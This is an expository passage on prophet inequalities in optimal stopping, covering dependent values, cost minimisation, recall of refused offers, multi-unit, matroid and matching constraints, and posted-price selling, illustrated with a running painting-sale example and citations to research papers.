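Dependence matters less when the prophet and the owner are compared by the difference between their averages and the amounts have a known ceiling. For values between 0 and 1, Allaart (2005), in *Prophet regions for discounted, uniformly bounded random variables*, quotes Hill and Kertz's result that the prophet's lead is at most (1 − 1/n)^n. That is 0.296 for three values and never more than 0.368, compared with 0.25 for independent values. On a scale from 0 to 9, the worst case with three offers is a sure 4, then a 6 with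 probability 2/3, then a 9 with probability 2/3, where every offer after a zero is also zero. The owner averages 4 and the prophet 6.67. Allaart also considers discounting, where each step of waiting multiplies the amounts by a factor β. If β is 27/32 or less, the largest possible lead is β/4 whether or not the values are independent.

### A sale that may end without warning

The same example also works as a sale of unknown length. Suppose n buyers would offer 1, M, M² and so on, but after each refusal the sale ends with probability 1 − 1/M. The owner again earns 1 on average and the prophet nearly n, even though the owner knows every amount and the exact odds of an early end.

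If buyers drop out independently of one another, a missing buyer counts as an offer of zero, and the guarantee of one half still holds. The guarantee fails when a single event removes all the remaining buyers, because their offers are then dependent.

### When low offers make later ones better

Dependence can also help the gambler. Rinott and Samuel-Cahn (1987), in *Comparisons of Optimal Stopping Values and Prophet Inequalities*, studied values for which

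P(Xi < ai, given X1 < a1, ..., Xi−1 < ai−1) ≤ P(Xi < ai)

for all amounts a1, ..., ai. In words, low values so far never make the next one more likely to be low. They proved that the best rule then earns at least as much as it would from independent values with the same individual distributions. A threshold rule still secures half of the prophet's reward.

The line of the proof that dependence can break still holds under this condition. The gambler reaches a step only after a run of low values, and here such a run can't reduce the average bonus at that step. *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations* (Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner, 2020) gives the proof for a similar condition, and only that line needs a new justification.

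The painting's original three buyers show both directions. The table changes only when the second buyer offers 12, which still happens half the time.

| The second buyer offers 12 | Best rule | Thresholds of 8 and 4 | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| independently of the first offer | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| only if the first offer is 6 | 11 | 11 | 12.8 |
| only if the first offer is 10 | 9 | 7 | 11.2 |

In the last row, the best rule accepts 6 and refuses 10, because a 10 means that a 12 is coming. No threshold rule does that. An owner who keeps the thresholds for independent offers makes both decisions wrongly, refusing 6 and accepting 10.

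### Offers with a common cause

When a shared cause affects every offer, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on whether the cause adds the same amount to each offer or multiplies each by the same factor.

In *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities*, Correa, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) first consider offers of the form Z + Xi, where Z is the same for all buyers and the Xi are independent. The owner knows all the distributions but sees only the sums. A fixed threshold is then too low when Z is high, since the first ordinary offer clears it, and too high when Z is low. They instead choose the threshold at random and take the last offer if no earlier one reached it, so the owner gets at least Z. Let E be the average of the largest Xi. A threshold of E/2 with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.2 guarantees 0.4 of the prophet's average. A refined version guarantees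 0.41, and no rule of this type can guarantee 0.475. Whether another type of rule could guarantee one half is open.

If the offers are Z · Xi, as when all buyers pay in a currency with an uncertain exchange rate, no rule guarantees more than 1/n of the prophet's expected value. In the proof, Z is spread over so wide a range that the size of an offer reveals almost nothing, and only the ratios between offers are informative. Each buyer makes the same top offer with a small probability μ, and otherwise makes a much lower offer that rises from one buyer to the next. Almost every offer is then much higher than the one before, whether or not it is the top one, so the owner stops at a top offer with probability about μ, while the prophet finds one with probability about nμ.

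Immorlica and colleagues study offers that are weighted sums of independent features, where several offers can depend on the same feature. For example, an employer's opinion of a candidate might combine the candidate's school, previous job and other features. If each feature affects at most s candidates, or each candidate has at most s features, the employer can secure a share of order 1/s of the prophet's expected value, and no rule can guarantee a share of higher order.

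A plain threshold can fail even for s = 2. Let feature i be worth 1/ε^i with probability ε^i and otherwise nothing, and let offer i be feature i plus ε times feature i + 1. An offer of 1/ε^i usually means that feature i is present, and the gambler should take it. Occasionally it comes from feature i + 1 instead, and the next offer will be at least 1/ε times as large. A fixed threshold that accepts the first kind of offer also accepts the second. For small ε, it earns at most 3 on average, while the prophet averages at least n/2.

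The remedy is to consider only a random subset of the offers, so that the first offer the gambler sees with a given feature is likely to be one where that feature counts fully. The threshold is then half the average of the largest such fresh part. Traces of other features can make the gambler stop sooner, but a half-mean threshold is safe whatever the probability of stopping. A median threshold can fail. If every value is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0, the median of the largest is 0, and a trace added to the first value makes the gambler take it. The proven constants are small, however. One version of the proof guarantees about 0.07/s, which for s = 2 is less than the 1/n from choosing blindly unless there are at least thirty offers.

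Sometimes the seller knows which buyers' offers may depend on each other, but not how. If each offer depends on at most D others, Correa, Fichtl and colleagues show that the seller can still guarantee a share of order 1/D of the prophet's reward. The buyers can be split into at most D + 1 groups so that no two dependent offers are in the same group. In at least one group, the expected largest offer is at least 1/(D + 1) of the prophet's reward. Offers within that group are pairwise independent, so a seller who considers only that group can guarantee 0.414 of its expected largest offer. For buyers who come as couples, D is 1 and the guarantee is about 0.2 of the prophet's reward.

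A buyer's value may also depend on what other buyers know. In *Optimal Stopping with Interdependent Values*, Mauras, Mohan and Reiffenhäuser (2024) give each buyer an independent private signal and let the signals jointly determine the values. If each value depends only on signals that have already arrived, and signals don't reinforce one another, a simple rule guarantees one quarter of the prophet's average. If values also depend on later signals, as for an investor who plans to resell, the best guarantee falls to order 1/n of that average. In their example, buyer i's value is 2^i if the last buyer's signal, uniform between 0 and 1, is at least 1 − 1/2^i, and otherwise 0. Every value averages 1 and is unknown until the last buyer arrives, so the owner must choose blind and earns 1 on average, while the prophet averages (n + 1)/2.

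### When the chooser pays

A traveller who must buy a plane ticket wants the lowest price. The prophet now pays the lowest price offered, and the competitive ratio is the prophet's average cost divided by the gambler's, so it still lies between 0 and 1.

When the gambler must buy one ticket and wants the lowest price, their expected cost can be arbitrarily many times the prophet's, even with two independent prices. For any M > 1, let the first ticket cost 1, and let the second cost M with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise. The second also costs 1 on average, so the gambler's expected cost is 1 whichever ticket they buy. The prophet pays 1 when the second ticket costs M and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/M.

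This is close to the example that limits the guarantee for rewards to one half. In both cases foresight is worth almost exactly 1, which nearly doubles a reward of 1 but removes almost all of a cost of 1. If prices have a known ceiling, the traveller can treat the saving below the ceiling as the reward, and the guarantee of one half applies to it. Suppose tickets never cost more than $3,000 and the prophet pays $400 on average, which saves $2,600. The traveller can then save at least $1,300 on average, but may pay as much as $1,700 on average.

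Identical distributions alone don't limit how much more the gambler pays than the prophet. *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs* (Li and Wu, 2026) cites an example with two independent prices, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x ≥ 1. The prophet pays 2 on average, while the gambler's average cost is infinite.

Their own results concern prices whose highest possible level is b times the lowest. If the prices are i.i.d., the gambler can keep the average cost within a factor of

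b^((1 − 1/n)^n)

of the prophet's, which is nearly the best possible. The thresholds depend only on b and n, so the gambler needn't know the distribution. For tickets between $300 and $3,000, b is 10. In a long sequence, the rule starts by accepting prices up to about $700, accepts up to about $1,210 halfway through, and accepts anything at the end. The average cost is at most 2.34 times the prophet's, a competitive ratio of about 0.43.

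For prices with different distributions, Li and Wu prove that a single threshold achieves a factor of 2√b and that no rule can improve on the order √b. Setting the threshold at √b times the lowest possible price shows where the √b comes from. A ticket at or below the threshold costs at most √b times the cheapest ticket on offer. If every earlier ticket is above the threshold, the traveller buys the last one, which also costs at most √b times the cheapest. This bound holds for every sequence of prices, so the prices need not be independent. For the plane tickets, the threshold is about $950 and the factor is 3.16.

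A traveller might also buy several tickets and pay only for the cheapest, as with free cancellation. Azar, Biran and Fiat (2026), in *Multi Choice Min Prophet*, ask how many of n tickets the traveller must buy to keep the cost within a constant factor of the prophet's. If the prices arrive in a fixed order, the average number needed can be of order n/ln n. If they arrive in random order, a constant multiple of the smaller of ln n and ln ln M is enough on average, where M is the lowest mean price divided by the mean of the lowest price, as in the two-ticket example. These results limit the average number of purchases because a strict cap of n − 1 cannot guarantee any constant factor, even for i.i.d. prices.

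Another remedy is to start the search earlier. In *Competition Complexity of Min-Prophet Inequalities*, Azar and Biran (2026) give the gambler k independent copies of the whole sequence and the prophet only one. For the gambler to pay at most 1 + ε times the prophet's average, k must be of order log log(M/ε) if the copies come one after another, and of order log(M/ε) if all the prices are shuffled together.

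In the shuffled case, the gambler accepts any price up to the median of the lowest price in one copy. If none appears, the gambler takes the last ticket from the supplier with the lowest mean price. That fallback costs M times the prophet's average, but the chance of needing it shrinks geometrically with k. The number of copies proven to be enough is still large, at 192 for M = 100 and ε = 0.1. If an opponent chooses the order, no number of copies is enough, because the opponent can put all the safe prices before all the risky ones.

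### Going back to a refused offer

A homeowner can often call back a buyer whose offer she refused last week, though the buyer may now offer less. *Lookback Prophet Inequalities* (Benomar, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) studies a gambler who, on stopping, can take the current value or a reduced amount for an earlier one. The reduction may depend on the earlier value and grow with the time since it appeared.

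"Lookback Prophet Inequalities" proves that in a fixed or random order, the best guarantee depends only on how much of a refused offer the gambler can recover in the long run. In a fixed order, it depends only on γ, the smallest share of a refused value that the gambler can recover, over all values and all later times. If an offer loses 10 percent a day, γ is zero and the worst-case guarantee stays at one half, because a long run of worthless offers may separate every two real ones, so that each refused offer has faded by the time the next real one arrives. A fixed fee for going back also makes γ zero, because the values may be small compared with the fee.

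If the gambler can always recover a share γ, the guarantee in a fixed order rises to 1/(2 − γ), which is 2/3 for γ = 1/2. One threshold t is enough, set so that the largest value reaches it with probability q = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), with a coin for ties. If no value reaches t, the gambler goes back to the best one. Let S be the average excess of the largest value over t, and let L be what the largest value contributes to the prophet's average when it is below t. Then

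prophet = qt + S + L,

gambler ≥ qt + (1 − q)S + γL.

Since L is at most (1 − q)t, the second line is at least 1/(2 − γ) of the first. No rule does better than this fraction when the first value is certain to be 1/(1 − γ) and the second has a mean of 1 but is zero except for a tiny chance of being very large. Taking the first value and waiting both earn 1/(1 − γ) on average, while the prophet earns nearly 1 more.

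If buyers the owner had turned down would still pay half their offers for the painting, the owner's best average would rise from 9 to 9.6. If they would still pay in full, the owner could hear every offer before choosing and match the prophet's average of 12.

### Acceptances that take time or fall through

A student who applies for a flat may wait days and then be turned down, while other flats disappear. *Prophet Inequalities with Delayed and Uncertain Acceptance* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) studies a gambler whose applications each succeed with a known probability after a random delay, during which the gambler can't consider anything else. If the delay averages d steps, the gambler can secure 1/(d + 2) of the average reward of a prophet who knows every value and every answer in advance.

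Without delay, the ratio is one half even if most applications fail, because the search resumes at once and a failed application is equivalent to an offer of zero. With delay, each application takes d + 1 steps on average. Suppose the first flat is worth 1 and is certain to accept, and the next d + 1 flats are each worth 1/ε and accept with a small probability ε. The student can apply for only one of the later flats, so they average 1 whichever flat they choose, while the prophet averages nearly d + 2.

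The proof extends the short argument from backward induction. Let Vi be the worth of being free to apply at step i, Zi the average worth after a failed application there, and p_i the chance of success. Martinez and colleagues show that

p_i · E[(Xi − V1)+] ≤ Vi − Zi.

The sum of the left side over all steps is at least the prophet's average minus V1. Each step's contribution to V1 falls within at most d + 1 waiting periods on average, so the sum of the right side is at most (d + 1)V1. The prophet's average is therefore at most (d + 2)V1.

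In the worst case, an expert who knows every flat's value in advance but not the landlords' answers gets 1/(d + 2) of the prophet's average, the same as the student.

The landlords' answers must be independent of one another. Suppose the flats are worth 1, M, M² and so on, and each landlord runs a stricter credit check than the one before. The student passes these checks with probability 1, 1/M, 1/M² and so on, and anyone who fails one check fails all the later ones. This is the rising-or-collapsing example again, and the student's share falls to about 1/n even without delay.

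### Checking the assumptions against past sales

A seller can look for dependence by comparing the later offers in past sales that had low early offers with the later offers in the other sales. This test misses rare events. With M = 100 in the opening example, there is an 82 percent chance that twenty past sales would all show an offer of 1 followed by nothing, and independent offers with the same distributions would usually look much the same. A seller whose average depends on rare, large offers therefore also needs to consider what could cause them.

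| Assumption | Sign of a violation in the records | Guarantee that is left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | After low offers, later ones are higher than usual | 0.5 under Rinott and Samuel-Cahn's condition |
| Independent values | In good sales, all offers are higher by a similar amount | 0.41, if the seller takes the last offer when none reaches the threshold |
| Independent values | In good sales, all offers are higher by a similar percentage | 1/n |
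| Independent values | Offers move together only among a few connected buyers | order 1/D, where each buyer has at most D connections |
| Non-negative rewards | Some outcomes are losses | 0.5 if the chooser may walk away, otherwise none |
| Non-negative rewards | The chooser pays and must buy | none in general, 1/√b if the highest price is at most b times the lowest |
| Known length | Individual buyers stayed away, unconnected with one another | 0.5 |
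| Known length | Some sales stopped abruptly, with no buyers afterwards | 1/n |
| Final refusals | Refused buyers came back and paid at least a share γ of their offers | 1/(2 − γ) |
| Immediate, certain sales | Accepted buyers withdrew after d further buyers had gone by, on average | 1/(d + 2) |

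## Accepting more than one value

A hotel with many rooms or a clinic with many appointments can accept several requests, up to some limit. The prophet then takes the allowed set of values with the largest total, and the gambler tries to get a fixed fraction of that total. In the most adaptable method, the gambler first makes a plan that respects the limit only on average, then carries out a fixed share of it. This method also works when the gambler may take only one value.

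### A plan that respects the limit on average

Suppose the painting's owner only had to sell one painting on average, and could sell two on some occasions and none on others. The best plan would choose which offers to accept by starting with the highest possible one and working down until their probabilities add up to 1.

| Planned sale | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from the third buyer | 0.2 | 4 |
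| 12 from the second buyer | 0.5 | 6 |
| 10 from the first buyer | 0.3 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 13 |

The first buyer offers 10 half the time, so the owner would accept that offer with probability 0.6. The plan is worth 13, which is the value of the ex-ante relaxation for this instance.

The relaxation is at least as large as the prophet's average, which is 12 here. The prophet takes the value of each buyer i with some probability qi, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The prophet's average gain from buyer i is at most what that buyer's highest values, taken with total probability qi, would contribute. The relaxation uses the best way to divide a total probability of 1 among the buyers, so its total is at least as large. It is also easier to calculate because it uses each buyer's distribution separately.

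### Carrying out half of the plan

An offer is a candidate if the plan would accept it. An owner who accepted the first candidate would reach the third buyer with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the planned sale for 20 would usually not happen. To prevent this, the owner sometimes refuses early candidates, aiming to sell to each buyer with exactly half the planned probability.

| Buyer | Chance of a candidate | Chance the painting is unsold | Owner accepts a candidate with probability | Chance of a sale |
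|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The owner averages 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.10 × 20 = 6.5, which is exactly half of 13.

This works for every plan. Let xi be the planned probability for buyer i, and suppose the owner has sold to each earlier buyer with half the planned probability. The painting is then still unsold with probability

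1 − (x1 + ... + x(i−1))/2,

which is at least 1/2, because the planned probabilities add up to at most 1. Whether it is unsold depends only on earlier offers and coin tosses, so it is independent of the current offer. The owner can therefore accept a candidate with probability 1/2 divided by the expression above. This number is never more than 1, and it makes the chance of a sale exactly xi/2. Repeating the step for each buyer in turn gives half of the relaxation, and so at least half of the prophet's reward.

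The method is called online contention resolution because the candidates compete for a limited number of places and the gambler must accept or reject each one immediately. *Optimal Stopping Problems and Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Livanos, 2024) also presents it as a fairness problem, in which a mayor selling the rights to run school canteens wants every interested buyer to have a guaranteed chance, but must answer each one before knowing who else will come.

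Some plans allow more than half. For the painting, the owner could carry out 5/9 of the plan and average 7.2, which is less than the best rule's 9 because the owner sometimes rejects a good offer on a coin toss. When the amounts vary continuously, Correa and colleagues replace the coin with a higher threshold that accepts equally often but brings in better amounts. The method's main advantage is that the same argument works for other limits.

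### Up to k values

Suppose the owner has two identical prints for sale and each buyer wants one. Backward induction now has to keep track of the number of prints left as well as the step. If V(i, j) is the worth of reaching step i with j prints, then

V(i, j) = E[max(Xi + V(i+1, j−1), V(i+1, j))].

The owner accepts an offer if it exceeds V(i+1, j) − V(i+1, j−1), the amount by which having one print fewer would reduce later earnings. Two prints would earn an average of 10 from the buyers after the first, and one print would earn 8, so the threshold for the first buyer is 2. The owner accepts either of the first buyer's possible offers and averages 16 in total. The prophet, who gets the two highest offers, averages 17.2, so the ratio is 0.93, compared with 0.75 for a single painting.

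With many units, the gambler has more chances to be wrong, but the errors largely cancel. Suppose 100 buyers who each offer 1 come first, followed by a large crowd in which each person has a tiny chance of offering 2, and on average 50 do. A seller with 100 units does best to keep back 50 for the crowd. The number of high offers typically differs from 50 by 5 or 6, and each unit of error costs 1, so the seller loses 5.6 on average from the prophet's 150, or 3.8 percent. With 10,000 units and everything else scaled up to match, the loss is 0.38 percent. The typical error grows only tenfold when the number of units grows a hundredfold, so with k units the lost share shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

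Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved the first bounds for this problem in 2007. The guaranteed ratio is at least

1/(1 + √(8 ln k / k)),

and no rule can guarantee more than 1/(1 + √(1/(512k))). For k = 100, these are 0.62 and 0.996. According to *Static Pricing for Single Sample Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities* (2024), a single fixed price is enough to approach 1 at the first of these rates.

To see why, suppose the seller sets the price so that k − d buyers reach it on average. This loses at most a share d/k of the relaxation for k units, because the price cuts off only the lowest of the planned sales. Every buyer who reaches the price gets a unit unless the seller has run out. The chance that k or more buyers reach the price is at most e^(−d²/(2k)), by a standard bound on the number of independent events that occur. Taking d = √(2k ln k) makes this bound 1/k. For 100 units, the seller aims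 for about 70 sales and secures about 0.69 of the relaxation.

Alaei (2011), in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions*, removed the logarithm by extending the half-plan idea. The seller sometimes withholds units from early buyers at random, so that late buyers have the same chance of being offered one. This secures

1 − 1/√(k + 3),

which is one half for one unit and 0.90 for a hundred.

Jiang, Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack*, found the best possible share of the plan for every k. Their seller offers each candidate a unit with the same overall probability γ, and gives priority to the situations in which the fewest units have sold. In the two-print example, the plan is to sell to the first buyer for certain, to the second at 12 and to the third at 20, for a total of 18. The owner can carry out three quarters of it:

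- The first buyer gets an offer of a print with probability 3/4.
- If the first buyer got none, the owner sells to the second buyer at 12. Otherwise the owner does so with probability 2/3.
- The third buyer can have a print whenever one remains, which also happens with probability 3/4.

This earns 13.5. The priority rule minimizes the chance that the owner runs out. The rule does worst when there are many buyers, each with a tiny probability of being a candidate.

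| Units k | Alaei's formula | Best possible share of the relaxation | Identical distributions, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 0.615 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.739 | 0.825 |
| 8 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.860 |

The guarantees in the third column also hold against the prophet, who never gets more than the relaxation. For two units, Jiang and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee more than 0.627 of the prophet's reward, so 0.615 is nearly the best possible guarantee against the prophet too.

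The last column extends the 1/n threshold for identical distributions so that each of the n values qualifies with probability k/n. In a long sequence, the number that qualify varies randomly around k, and the gambler takes all of them up to k. On average, the gambler takes a fraction 1 − k^k·e^(−k)/k! of the k planned values, or roughly 1 − 1/√(2πk).

With identical distributions, thresholds that change with the number of units left do much better than a fixed threshold. Kong and Murthy (2026), in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*, fix a distribution and let the number of values grow. For a very broad class of distributions, they prove that the best rule loses at most about ln k/(8k) of the prophet's reward when k is large. For k = 100 this is about 0.6 percent, compared with 4 percent for the best fixed threshold. In their setting, the share lost by the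 best rule shrinks to zero as the number of values grows, unless the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are not especially rare.

A popular shortcut is to accept each value with probability equal to the number of values the gambler may still take divided by the number left to see. A gambler who may take 25 of 600 values starts by accepting the top 4.2 percent of the distribution. If the gambler may still take 15 after seeing 300 values, the rule switches to the top 5 percent. When k, the total number the gambler may take, is large, the shortcut performs almost as well as the best rule. When k is 1, it guarantees only about half of what the best rule earns.

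### Matroids

Sometimes the limit depends on which values the gambler takes, not only on how many. Suppose the owner has several prints but has promised never to sell to two buyers in the same city. If the first two buyers live in the same city and the third lives elsewhere, the owner can sell to the third buyer and to only one of the first two.

This limit is a matroid, which means that every subset of an allowed set is also allowed. It also means that whenever one allowed set is larger than another, the smaller set can gain a member from the larger one and still be allowed. For example, the first and third buyers form a larger allowed set than the second buyer alone, and the third buyer can join the second. If the second buyer insisted on owning the only print, neither of the others could join, so the limit would not be a matroid. A limit of k values is also a matroid.

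Robert Kleinberg and Matthew Weinberg proved in 2012 that the gambler can secure half of the prophet's reward under any matroid. Hanrui Zhang (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems*, notes that this is the best possible constant. Kleinberg and Weinberg's threshold is half the expected loss that taking a value causes. To compute it, imagine a fresh and independent set of offers from all the buyers. Let rest(A) be the average total of the best set that could be added to the values A already taken. The threshold for value i is

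(rest(A) − rest(A with i))/2.

With one painting, rest is the prophet's average before a sale and zero afterwards, so the threshold is half of E[max Xi], as in the one-value proof. With two prints and no promises about cities, rest is 17.2 at the start and 8.8 after a sale to the first buyer, so the first threshold is half the difference, 4.2. After that sale, the threshold is 4.4. The owner averages 16, the same as with the best rule.

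The proof again splits the reward into a baseline and a bonus. Each value taken contributes its threshold to the baseline, and these thresholds add up to half the total drop in rest. If m is the prophet's average and A is the final set, the baseline is therefore (m − rest(A))/2 on average.

To bound the bonus, consider the best set that fresh offers could add to A. The gambler could have taken each member when its value arrived, since the set taken by then was contained in A. Each member's excess over its threshold therefore counts towards the average bonus. This step uses independence, because a threshold depends only on earlier values, so a fresh offer has the same average excess as the real one. By the matroid property, the thresholds of these members add up to at most rest(A)/2. The bonus is therefore at least rest(A)/2, and the baseline and the bonus together are at least m/2.

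### Several resources, and requests of different sizes

Bayrak, Pınar and Vohra give a more mechanical way to prove such results in *Prophet Inequalities via Linear Programming*, starting from the prophet's choices instead of the relaxation. In the one-painting example, the prophet accepts a first offer of 6 or 10 with probability 0.4, a second offer of 12 with probability 0.8, and a third offer of 20 always. The gambler tries to accept each amount with half the prophet's probability, which is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. This is possible because the prophet sells at most one painting on average, so at every step the gambler still has the painting with probability at least one half. The gambler then averages exactly 6.

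Bayrak and colleagues state the general problem as a linear program, which maximizes a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. They prove that a gambler can achieve a set of acceptance probabilities if, at every step, the expected remaining capacity is large enough for the next probability. To prove a prophet inequality, it is then enough to scale down the prophet's probabilities until they meet this condition.

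With K different resources, such as staff hours, rooms and equipment, the method scales by 1/(K + 1). On average, the gambler has then used at most a share 1/(K + 1) of each resource. Even if shortages of different resources never coincide, at least 1/(K + 1) of the next request can go ahead. For K = 1 this gives one half. The method also gives one half for polymatroids, the divisible counterpart of matroids, even when capacity depends on the values seen so far, for example when high prices justify switching on extra servers.

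These results let the gambler serve part of a request. If the gambler must serve each request fully or not at all, and the requests take up different shares of one resource, the guarantee is lower. Jiang and colleagues prove that the best possible share of the relaxation is then

1/(3 + e^(−2)), or about 0.319.

The best rule also reverses the priority used for identical units. It gives priority to requests that arrive when the resource is already partly used but still has room for them, because the last request may need the whole resource. A clinic that expects a few full-day operations should therefore schedule short appointments on the same days and leave other days empty.

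### Matchings

In a matching problem, each value belongs to a pair, such as a worker and a job. The pairs arrive one at a time, and the gambler can accept a pair only if neither member has already been matched. Each accepted pair therefore makes two members unavailable for later pairs.

The half-plan argument still works with one third in place of one half. Suppose the plan matches each worker and each job at most once on average, and the gambler carries out a third of it. When a pair arrives, the worker is already taken with probability at most 1/3, and so is the job, so both are free with probability at least 1/3. The gambler can therefore accept the pair with exactly a third of its planned probability.

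The bound of 1/3 comes from adding the two risks as if they never overlapped. Sometimes both members of a pair are already taken, so a more careful analysis gives a slightly better bound. According to *Optimal Item Pricing in Online Combinatorial Auctions*, a method from 2020 achieves 0.337. MacRury, Ma and Grammel later proved that the same method guarantees 0.344, and 0.349 if every pair joins members of two separate groups, such as workers and jobs.

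A gambler who instead fixes a price for each worker and job in advance, and accepts a pair whose value is at least the sum of the two prices, can't guarantee more than 1/3. No rule can guarantee more than 3/7, or about 0.429. The best guarantee for matchings is therefore below one half, but its exact value is still unknown.

### Arbitrary limits, and making big decisions first

Suppose again that the second buyer insists on owning the only print. The owner can sell either to the second buyer alone or to both the first and third. In the original order, the best plan is to accept the first buyer's offer and then the third's, which together average 12. The prophet averages 13.6. If the buyers came in reverse order, the owner would also average 13.6, because the owner would know whether the 20 was available before deciding about the smaller offers.

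*Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) presents the general principle that it is better to settle large decisions early under uncertainty. The principle matters most when the limit on which values can be accepted together may be any rule that also allows every subset of an allowed set.

Under such limits, the gambler cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the prophet's average. Suppose there are 10,000 separate groups of five values, and the gambler may take values from only one group. Each value is 1 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. A given group is all ones with probability 1/3,125, so among 10,000 groups the prophet almost always finds one, and averages nearly 5. The gambler must commit to a group on taking the first 1, and the group's other four values add at most 0.8 on average, for a total of at most 1.8. Larger groups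 make the ratio worse, although the number of groups needed grows very quickly.

Rubinstein and Singla combine this difficulty with a bad order. Their instance has layers of values, from many small ones to a few large ones, and each layer is worth about the same to the prophet. The small values arrive first. Accepting even a modest share of them commits the gambler to one set of large values, most of which turn out to be zero, while refusing them gives up their worth. The loss from the order multiplies the loss from having to choose a group.

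Hanrui Zhang settled how fast the best guarantee falls as the number of values n grows. The last column shows the result of each formula for a million values, without the unknown constants, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Order of arrival | Best guarantee is of order | Formula at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | log log n / (log n)² | 0.014 |
| Random | 1 / log n | 0.072 |
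| Chosen by the gambler | log log n / log n | 0.19 |

When the values arrive in random order, the gambler can imitate the ideal order. Rubinstein and Singla divide the sequence into about log n blocks and consider only values of one size in each block, moving from the largest size to the smallest. Their method doesn't require knowing the distributions, and Hanrui Zhang proves that knowing them can improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

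When the gambler chooses the order, Hanrui Zhang first considers values that are zero with some probability and otherwise follow an exponential distribution, whose scale determines their typical size. Visiting such values in decreasing order of scale gives the gambler half of the prophet's reward under any of these limits. He then approximates every other distribution by a mixture of roughly log n / log log n such distributions, which causes the rest of the loss.

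### The best rule without foresight

A guarantee this low against the prophet may reflect the prophet's advantage more than any weakness in the rule. The rule can also be compared with the best rule available to someone who knows only the distributions. In the example of a sure 1 followed by a long shot, taking the sure 1 does as well as that best rule.

When the order of the values is known, backward induction finds the optimal rule for accepting one value, and the calculation is nearly as easy for selling up to k identical units. With 30 buyers and 10 units, the owner needs at most 300 thresholds, one for each combination of buyer and number of units left.

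For other limits, the worth of continuing depends on exactly which values the gambler has taken. The gambler should accept a value if it exceeds the difference between the worth of continuing without it and the worth of continuing with it. A seller with 20 different items may face more than a million combinations of sold and unsold items at every step. Jiang and colleagues note that the literature regards such problems with many resources as generally intractable. The guarantees in Hanrui Zhang's table allow the gambler unlimited computing time, so a seller may not be able to work out a rule that achieves them in practice.

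For matchings in which buyers arrive one at a time, Papadimitriou, Pollner, Saberi and Wajc proved in 2021 that approximating the best rule beyond a certain constant factor is PSPACE-hard, so a fast method for doing so is very unlikely to exist. They also gave a fast method that earns at least 0.51 of the best rule's average, whereas no method can guarantee more than half of the prophet's average in this problem.

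The relaxation is useful whether the gambler is compared with the prophet or with the best rule. The best rule never earns more than the prophet, and the prophet never earns more than the value of the relaxation, so a gambler who carries out half of the plan earns at least half of what either would. Jiang and colleagues use this to split a problem with many resources into one small problem per resource, which avoids tracking every combination.

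## Selling one item at posted prices

So far, the painting's owner has received whatever a buyer offered. But a buyer who would pay 10 and knows that the owner accepts anything above 6 will offer only a little more than 6. The owner can avoid this by posting a price. Each buyer in turn then either pays it and takes the painting or leaves.

In a posted-price sale, each value in the gambler's game becomes a buyer's valuation, the most that buyer would pay, and the threshold becomes the price. The seller and the buyer split the gambler's reward. The seller's revenue is the price, which is the baseline in the proof that one threshold secures half. The buyer gets the bonus, the amount by which the valuation exceeds the price. The revenue and the bonus add up to the welfare of the sale, which is the item's value to whoever receives it.

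Suppose the amounts in the painting example are valuations, and the owner posts the same price to all three buyers.

| Price | Chance of a sale | Revenue | Buyers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The item sells to the same buyers at any price above 6 and up to 10, so raising the price within this range leaves welfare at 9 while revenue rises from 4.8 to 8. A city renting out a market stall might be content with any of these prices, but a seller who wants revenue needs a further calculation.

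### Honest buyers and half the welfare

Suppose the owner asked each buyer for a valuation and promised to sell at 10 to the first who reported at least 10. A buyer who would pay 12 gains 2 by telling the truth and nothing by reporting less than 10. A buyer who would pay 6 could get the painting by reporting 10, but would lose 4. The report affects whether the buyer gets the painting but not the price, so lying can't help. Posting a take-it-or-leave-it price of 10 has the same effect, and buyers don't have to report their valuations.

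The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, has this property too. It gives the item to whoever values it most, so its welfare is E[max Xi], or 12 for the painting, and no auction can do better. Half that amount is the half-mean threshold. Since welfare here equals the gambler's reward, posting this price secures at least half of the best auction's welfare. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016) turns the division into baseline and bonus into a general method that bounds the seller's revenue and the buyers' gain separately.

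Welfare here means willingness to pay. In their textbook draft, Correa and colleagues imagine giving away a used bicycle to someone who will make good use of it. Selling it at a posted price would get it to such a person only if the people who would use it most would also pay the most for it, which may not be true when some are much poorer than others.

The price that protects welfare can earn very little revenue. Suppose the only buyer values an item at 1000 with probability 1/1000 and at 0 otherwise. The average valuation is 1, so the rule sets a price of 0.5. Average welfare is then 1, as much as any auction could achieve, but the seller earns only 0.0005 on average. A price of 1000 would earn 1 on average.

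### Virtual values

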